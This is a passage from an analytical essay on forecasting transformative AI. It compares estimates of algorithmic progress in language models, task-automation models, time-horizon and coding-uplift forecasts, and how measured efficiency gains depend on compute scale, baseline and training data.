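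Davidson gives arguments for both a small and a large gap. One argument for a small gap is that human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human cognitive tasks, a model three times larger might be enough to cross the gap, and training it would take only about ten times as much compute. Another is that a business can't easily hand over a fifth of a job when the job's tasks all depend on one another, so AI that can do the first 20% in practice may already be close to doing the rest.

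The case for a large gap is that AI's unusual strengths could let it take over many tasks long before it could do the others. It does well where developers have plenty of training data, where memorising facts helps and where answers are easy to check. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, with methods that never came near automating all of it. He also expected GPT-style models to solve some language benchmarks with about 4 orders of magnitude less training compute than others, and tasks across the economy vary more than language benchmarks do. I find this the stronger side of his argument, because the comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single scale, which leaves out the unevenness that the gap is supposed to measure.

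The tasks that AI can't yet do act as bottlenecks. Suppose AI takes over 20% of the tasks in AI research and people move to the other 80%. Each remaining task then gets 1.25 times as much human effort, so research goes about 1.25 times as fast. With 40% automated, the figure is 1.67. Davidson's guesses are slightly higher, at 1.3 and 1.8. By the same rule, automating 90% of the tasks could speed up research at most tenfold, however fast the AI was, because people would still have to do the last 10%.

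Even so, in Davidson's model, AI that has mastered the easier sub-problems helps researchers with the harder ones, so progress accelerates as fewer remain unsolved. This has the opposite effect on the halving time from the one Cotra had in mind. She considered only how a slow sub-problem holds back overall progress.

The model works less well when one sub-problem is far harder than the others, because its code uses the same gap to set the thresholds for the easiest and hardest tasks. If a forecaster makes the hardest tasks a thousand times more demanding and leaves the 20% threshold alone, the compute needed to automate the first 5% of tasks falls about 12-fold, even though a harder final task should not make the first ones easier. Early automation attracts investment in the model, so a harder final task can make the investment boom start earlier.

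Physical work enters Davidson's model mainly as a limit on economic output. If physical capital and technology stayed fixed, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold, because goods such as houses also require materials and machinery. Output could rise further once AI improved the technology or people built more capital.

### Shared methods and alternative routes

One reply to the sub-problem argument is that the sub-problems may not each need separate training. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a single general model, leads in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. In 2020, Cotra considered a similar possibility, that a model could learn most of the concepts it needs by predicting what comes next in its data and then need very little extra training for each skill. If 90% of the compute went into that shared training, a new ability would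 add little to the total compute, and the halving time would depend mostly on the shared training.

This reply is convincing for language, mathematics and computer use. It is weaker for robots, where general models have a much shorter record. The reply also weakens the six-problem checklist, whose author maintains that language models have made no progress on any of the six. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive games. That result is hard to reconcile with no progress on generalisation.

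Another reply is that AI could transform the economy without every ability on the list. Cotra thinks an automated scientist and engineer would have to speed up research by much more than tenfold, but it might need little motor control if people carried out the physical experiments. With three independent abilities at 50% each, dropping motor control doubles the joint probability from 12.5% to 25%. If the abilities are perfectly correlated, the joint probability is 50% with or without motor control.

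However, people could become the bottleneck on this route. Cotra expected that human researchers would be unable to keep up with the pace it requires, and laboratory technicians probably would be too. Research done on computers, including much of AI research, avoids most of this problem, but research on new materials or medicines does not.

Forecasters may also wrongly treat the checklist's conditions as independent. The probability of each condition after the first should assume that the earlier ones have been met. If researchers have solved planning, continual learning and data efficiency, AI is very capable and there is probably a lot of money for research, so the remaining problems are more likely to be solved. If the first of six problems has a 50% chance of being solved and each later one has a 90% chance given the earlier successes, the joint probability is 30%, compared with 1.6%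 for six independent problems at 50% each. A forecaster can also make the answer as small as they like by dividing the problems more finely. Data efficiency and generalisation, for example, overlap so much that a method that solved one might solve most of the other.

Assuming perfect correlation would be just as wrong, because self-driving improved much more slowly than software engineering in METR's data. METR observes that when AI automates a whole field will probably depend on the last skills it acquires. Few benchmarks cover the skills on which AI is furthest behind, so forecasters have the least evidence about the rates of progress that matter most for this argument.

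## Estimates from language models and broad capability indices

Cotra's halving times for neural networks came mostly from image recognition. Researchers have since estimated the rate for language models, which are a closer proxy for a transformative model. They first measured progress by how well models predict text, and later by indices that combine many benchmarks. Their central estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year, which correspond to halving times of about eight months and two months.

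### Predicting text

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It measures performance by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. Earlier experiments had shown how loss depends on size and data when methods stay fixed:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To model change over time, the paper lets each parameter and each piece of text contribute more every year, at rates estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

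The fitted halving time is 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted results for models left out of the fit had a median halving time of 7.8 months. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval for the efficiency gain with updated data, and it now runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

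At this pace, algorithms would have improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. No pair of models in the data shows a saving that large, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to match the models of 2023. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain was about 7x, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. These figures cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers then teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

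The fit also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could distort the result. Suppose laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less to produce a leading model. Among models from the same year, those trained on more data will then tend to have worse methods, so extra data will look less useful than it is. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the benefit of extra data, so underestimating that benefit makes the estimate too high. If the laboratories with the best methods instead use the most data, the estimate will be too low.

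In Whitfill's simulations, the true growth rate of data efficiency was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better methods tended to be used with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to be used with more (a correlation of 0.5). The error in the real estimate might be larger. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit to models from 2012 to 2023. Taken at face value, this gap means the fit overstates the growth rate about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

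Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The full correction is also hard to reconcile with a direct comparison that Epoch AI describes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing it with other GPT models implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. Some of that gain may come from post-training, but a six-year halving time would allow less than a twofold gain between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

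### One scale for many benchmarks

Top models often reach the maximum score on a benchmark within a year or two, which is too soon to establish a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their equation is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the ImageNet equation. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score 23% and 88%.

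Researchers can estimate how much harder a new benchmark is than an old one from the scores of models tested on both. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with rescaled numbers and regular updates.

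To get from capability to compute, they assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay fixed, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained in the same way, averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore added as much capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability had a halving time of 4.6 months.

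The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x, because extra compute appears to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less. Ho and colleagues don't know why it helped them less.

| Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, following the most capable models | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| k from the Llama families, following the models with the best methods | 9x (3x to 40x) |
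| k from all models together | 2.7x to 3.5x |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20x (7x to 40x) |
| Lines through models of similar capability | 10x (2x to 400x) |

Estimating k from all models together makes progress look too slow. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains from methods get attributed to compute. The regression has a similar problem because compute and methods improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Llama families avoid this problem, but they include only 12 models.

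Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated the scores by targeting particular benchmarks. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publish than on other benchmarks. That is about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This gives some reassurance about targeting but little evidence about transfer to real work, because both groups consist of benchmarks and the collection leans towards subjects such as mathematics.

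### Lines through the cheapest models

A simpler approach needs no equation linking capability to compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied it to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He chose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and listed the models that reached that score. He kept only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. He plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fitted a line, whose slope gives the orders of magnitude of compute saved per year.

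Two of Alibaba's models illustrate how to calculate the halving time. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens and adding 10% for post-training gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About 7.5 months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute fell 11-fold, or about 3.5 halvings, so the halving time was 2.2 months and the annual gain was 47x.

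Qwen3 was 11 times cheaper to train than the older model, but some of that saving depended on spending more to run it. Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, and it produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that running the test cost about $38 for Qwen3, 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

Scher repeated the line fit at many score thresholds. The median slope was 16x a year, a halving time of about three months. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

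The individual slopes range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The slowest comes from two models released five weeks apart. The fastest comes from six models released within seven months, starting with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute. Grok 3 had used far more compute than the best existing methods required, so the gap doesn't reflect a tenfold saving discovered in that week. Leaving out this threshold reduces the weighted average from 57x to about 25x, while the median stays at about 16x.

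Comparing only two models can give even stranger results. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 244 million in a year.

Errors in the compute figures also tend to make progress look faster. Because the method keeps the models that used the least compute, one underestimate can set the slope, whereas models with overestimated compute are usually excluded. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year because a few models had the wrong compute figures. The figures also generally leave out post-training compute, even though post-training raises the scores. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of these models, but Grok 4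 used a lot, and developers publish too little data to estimate a trend.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT's training depended on BERT's output.

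### Catching up and reaching new capabilities

The fitted lines measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has reached it. A forecast of transformative AI requires an estimate of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a capability that no model has yet reached. Distillation helps much more with catching up. As Epoch AI explains, if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer reach higher abilities with the same 10^25 FLOP.

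Followers also have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible, and they may know how the first developer achieved it. They can use existing models to write training data or help with engineering. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for predicting how quickly a dangerous capability will spread to developers with less compute, but they may be too fast for predicting when it will first appear.

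Suppose that the compute needed to match last year's best model falls 20-fold in a year, while the compute needed for a transformative model falls only fivefold. In the earlier example, with a gap of 12 OOMs and physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the correct fivefold rate closes the gap in 9.6 years. A forecaster who used the 20-fold catch-up rate would get 6.5 years.

However, catch-up may not always be faster. In the ImageNet equation, better methods saved the most compute at the highest accuracies, and the same could be true of language models at the frontier.

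Progress towards new capabilities is hard to measure because nobody has carried out the training run needed for comparison, which would reach the new capability with the old methods. Researchers have to train smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate. Ho and colleagues use the Llama slopes for this extrapolation in their main estimate, which also leaves out models known to be distilled. Their estimate of 6x a year is therefore closer to what a forecaster needs than Scher's 16x to 60x, although it is based on 12 models and developers often don't disclose distillation.

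### An estimate from time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's 50% time horizon. They estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families that doubling training compute, with methods fixed, lengthens the horizon by about 37%. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which by their estimate requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Physical compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so better algorithms and data supplied the remaining 3.5-fold growth (95% interval about 2-fold to 37-fold).

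| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Halving time | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction | 2.7x | 8.4 months | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5x | 6.6 months | 2x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 38 benchmarks | 6x | 4.6 months | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Survey of estimates | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x to 50x |
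| MIRI, overall view | Ten benchmarks and other evidence | 20x | 2.8 months | 2x to 200x |

Epoch AI's best guess comes from a February 2026 newsletter post by Anson Ho, an author of both the text-prediction and the 38-benchmark studies. His range is an 80% interval. He puts the rate above most pre-training estimates because he includes post-training, where early reasoning models brought roughly 10x gains on some science and mathematics benchmarks. He also thinks it is unlikely to be a coincidence that different methods all give estimates of several times a year.

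I give this agreement less weight than Ho does. The three estimates based on recent models all use Epoch AI's training compute figures, and two of them use Llama 3.1 to judge what extra compute achieves. Whitfill's objection about differences between laboratories also applies to almost any estimate from models that developers chose to build. Researchers could avoid this problem only by running experiments in which they set the compute and methods themselves.

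The later estimates may be higher partly because progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. These averages would not clearly show how compute scale and better data affect the measured rates.

### Forecasts based on task length

Some forecasters now choose a measured trend, decide what value would correspond to an important milestone, and work out when the trend will reach it, instead of starting from an assumed compute requirement such as Cotra's. The trend already includes improvements in both physical compute and algorithms, so this method needs no separate halving time if both keep improving at their past rates.

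The halving time matters again if the pace of compute growth or algorithmic progress changes. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so halving compute growth would also halve the rate of algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

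This dependence could greatly lengthen a forecast like Cotra's. In the example with a gap of 12 OOMs and a 16-month halving time, closing the gap took 32 years when growth in physical compute slowed to one doubling every two years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, it would take about 57 years. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption implies that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, so it would fail if automated research did so.

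The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows AI to speed up research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used the time-horizon trend to set the effective compute required for this milestone, then simulated how quickly compute, human research and AI assistance would bring effective compute to that level.

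Both the required horizon and the shape of the trend are uncertain. Suppose today's horizon is 16 hours, it doubles every four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching 2,000 hours then takes seven doublings, or 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching it takes 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, reaching it takes 38 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the assumption about successive doublings in the full model could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The full model has 33 parameters, and METR's alternative has 8.

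New measurements can also move the forecast quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised time horizons and results for newer models.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which the project's forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from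 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Uplift is easier to relate to the milestone than a time horizon is, but harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4x in April 2026, while a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which probably understated the true figure. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation puts the milestone about 44 months away, in spring 2030.

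The three approaches gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the approaches are not independent, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for each and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically possible. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

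Even a correct date for the Automated Coder would not be a date for transformative AI, and reliability is one reason. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability. A company can't replace its engineers with a system that fails half the time unless it can easily detect the failures.

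Research also requires choosing which experiments to run, and the AI Futures Model includes this skill, research taste, separately from coding. The model has a milestone for automated coding and a later one for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between the two could be short if AI research speeds up enough after coding is automated. But that depends on how much research taste improves with effective compute, and forecasters have much less data on this than on coding. Neither METR's software tasks nor coding uplift measures how fast AI is improving at physical work.

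## How measured rates depend on compute scale, baseline and data

Experiments on language models suggest that the fraction of compute a new method saves can depend on the size of the training run. Some of the most important improvements save a larger fraction as runs grow, and others save a smaller one. Halving times are usually calculated as if a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. If the savings do vary with scale, there may be no single halving time that a forecaster can apply to a transformative model.

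### A saving that grows with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match the new method's performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define this gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C. The new method halves the compute needed at every scale if f(C) is always 2. But if f(C) rises with C, a published gain is correct only for training runs of one size.

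They fitted curves to two kinds of language model. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which was standard before 2017, reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer compares all the pieces of a passage with one another directly. Their fits for an LSTM and an early-style Transformer are

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089).

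No model can reduce the loss below 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14x |
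| 10^18 | 6 × 10^19 | 62x |
| 10^20 | 3 × 10^22 | 280x |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300x |

The Transformer's advantage grows about 4.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in its compute, even with no further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace the advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year, which looks like steady algorithmic progress with a halving time of 18 months. A researcher with a fixed compute budget would see one jump when the Transformer arrived and no progress afterwards.

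### Removing improvements from a small model

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for the decade or so to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

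Most components made little difference. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. AdamW, a variant of the Adam rule for adjusting parameters, saved 1.67-fold over a simpler rule. A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, the step that transforms signals within each layer, saved 1.17-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

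The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, gives a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. For the four changes that separate an early Transformer from a modern one, multiplying gives 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit one another. The swap would exaggerate how much better modern engines are. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will overstate progress for the same reason.

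The 7.9-fold figure applies to models as good as a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for three improvements they could not test: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

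### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues think that scale explains most of this gap. In their own runs, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when they compared the two at a lower loss. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute budgets of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x |
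| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Improvements assumed to save the same at every scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The second row shows the gain from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula under which the two rules perform almost equally at 10^20 FLOP, but the newer one reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and would reduce it about 10,000-fold at 10^30. The last figure has little practical meaning, because developers would have noticed the mistake long before they reached that scale. It is also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 rule.

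The first two rows make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. A 3,360-fold gain corresponds to 2.1x a year, or a halving time of about 11 months, compared with about 8 months in the earlier estimate. The remaining 6.5-fold difference could come from better data, inventions that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

Those errors could be large. The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, almost five OOMs below the 2023 budget. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further, because an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer, about eight OOMs beyond the largest LSTM they trained. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged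 from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 22,000-fold estimate they set out to explain. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is firmer than the estimate of the total, since it held across that whole range. The finding that small developers gained much less than large ones is also firmer than that estimate. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress at perhaps 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

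### Growth of 63% a year, or none

The rate also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues find that its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, stays at 2x.

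A forecast needs a baseline that matches its compute requirement. Cotra's requirement assumes the methods of 2020, when developers already had the Transformer. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM since then does not reduce that requirement, so a trend that includes this lead makes the requirement appear to fall too fast. Cotra did not give this reason for lengthening a halving time, and it applies mainly to trends that begin before 2017. Estimates that use Meta's Llama models to judge what extra compute achieves avoid most of the problem, because those models are modern Transformers.

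The growth rate of exactly zero comes from assuming that mixture-of-experts models halve the compute needed at every scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, instead found that their advantage over dense models rises with compute, reaching more than sevenfold in a model with 17.5 billion parameters. If that is right, progress since 2020 also includes inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow.

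Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much of the measured rate depends on growing compute, using figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues. The halving time is about 7 months if compute grows as it did from 2017 to 2025, and about 13 months if compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute comes from the switch to the Transformer.

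### Better models and better data

Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 experiment that compared the contributions of data and better models, though they ran no experiments on data themselves. The researchers who ran it chose one published model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

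At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51x a year. Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24x a year. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The compute savings seem to overlap, however. Independent savings would multiply to 44-fold, but changing both at once cut compute by about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57x a year. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 18 months, which is much slower than most other estimates for language models.

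The split between data and model improvements could be different at the frontier. Small models have little spare capacity, so low-quality training text hurts them more than it hurts large ones. Many model improvements are also meant to keep very large training runs stable or fit them into memory, so they may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP but still be essential at 10^26.

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also attributes a large share of progress to data. The essay separates changes to the core learning algorithm from methods for handling long texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and new techniques, such as reasoning, that don't fit an efficiency figure. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the correct settings for it, changes to the core algorithm have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018. Gains from hardware tuning can't keep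 compounding, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. If a developer buys more chips, loses efficiency in connecting them and then recovers it with better software, the result is more compute, and counting the software as an algorithmic gain as well would inflate the total.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from hardware tuning and 8x from data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP, together by 40-fold in seven years, which is a halving time of 16 months. Byrnes guessed this split to fit the known total, so it is evidence that data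 could plausibly play a large role, but not a measurement of that role.

Other researchers go further and attribute most of the recent progress to data. They point out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, and they credit Qwen3's larger and more carefully targeted training data for the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, though, because training a model of the same size on more text also takes more compute.

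### Tasks for which data is scarce

If better data drives most of the trend, a forecast depends on whether the transformative task will also benefit from it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence that the benefit varies by task. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and trained models on the closest matches. Compared with unfiltered text, this selection reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 4.7 on average. In one collection of web text, the factor ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of everyday language, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

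Part of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Large models trained on unfiltered text averaged 63.3% on the ten benchmarks. Selecting documents for those benchmarks raised the average to 66.5%, and selecting for 39 different benchmarks raised it about half as much, to 65.0%. But models trained on text chosen for the ten benchmarks ranked third on the other 39, behind models trained on more broadly chosen text, so some of the gain on the ten came at the expense of other abilities.

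These conditions favour transfer, because web text can help to answer the questions in both sets of benchmarks. Selecting web documents works only if suitable ones exist. The web has plenty of school science, but few complete records of months-long research projects and almost no records of the forces on a robot's fingers as it ties a knot. For such tasks, developers have to pay experts, build practice environments or generate the data with AI. The speed at which researchers learned to sort web pages is a poor guide to how quickly developers can obtain data in these ways.

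A benchmark can also understate how useful a dataset is. In the September 2026 experiment, a dataset called the Pile did much worse than the 2019 dataset, although it was newer and larger. The Pile contains medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, which help little with easy general-knowledge questions. It might well have been the better dataset for an AI system meant to do professional work. Measured gains from data can therefore be lower or higher than the gains on a transformative task.

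The value of filtering training data also changes with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they trained on it for long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because it could still learn which words tend to occur together.

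Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, for the whole of a 240-trillion-token web archive, training on raw text would overtake training on text from a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, but below the 10^31 FLOP that Cotra considered typical for even a short-horizon transformative model. The compute saving from filtering could therefore have disappeared by the time a developer attempted a run of that size. This is a long extrapolation, and it covers web text from before 2023 rather than the expert and synthetic data that developers now buy or generate. Still, the benchmark-matching experiments also favored lighter filtering at larger scale, with the best policy keeping about 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP and about 30% at 10^23.

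### Running the trend backwards

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky tested the idea of a single multiplier by applying it to the past. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, methods from before 2017 should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and methods from 2006 should have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. With about 50 times as much compute, researchers in 2006 should have been able to reproduce anything deep learning had achieved by 2021.

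Yudkowsky found these conclusions absurd, because the researchers of 2006 could not have used the extra compute. They had no standard way to turn that much of it into one better model. They struggled to train networks more than a few layers deep, and making a network wider did little to improve it. In 2007, the leading entry in a contest to predict Netflix users' film ratings averaged the predictions of 107 separate models.

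The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support the first of these examples. They estimate that even at 2017 compute levels, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a Transformer, and GPT-2 came later. Nobody has tested the Go example in this way, but chess shows a similar pattern. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, quotes Paul Christiano's comparison of a modern program with Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, in which modern algorithms could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute. Over roughly 20 years, that gives a halving time of about three and a half years, slightly longer than the two to three years in Yudkowsky's test. But Christiano adds that the old algorithms basically can't be scaled up to modern play, so the gain has no useful upper limit at today's level of chess.

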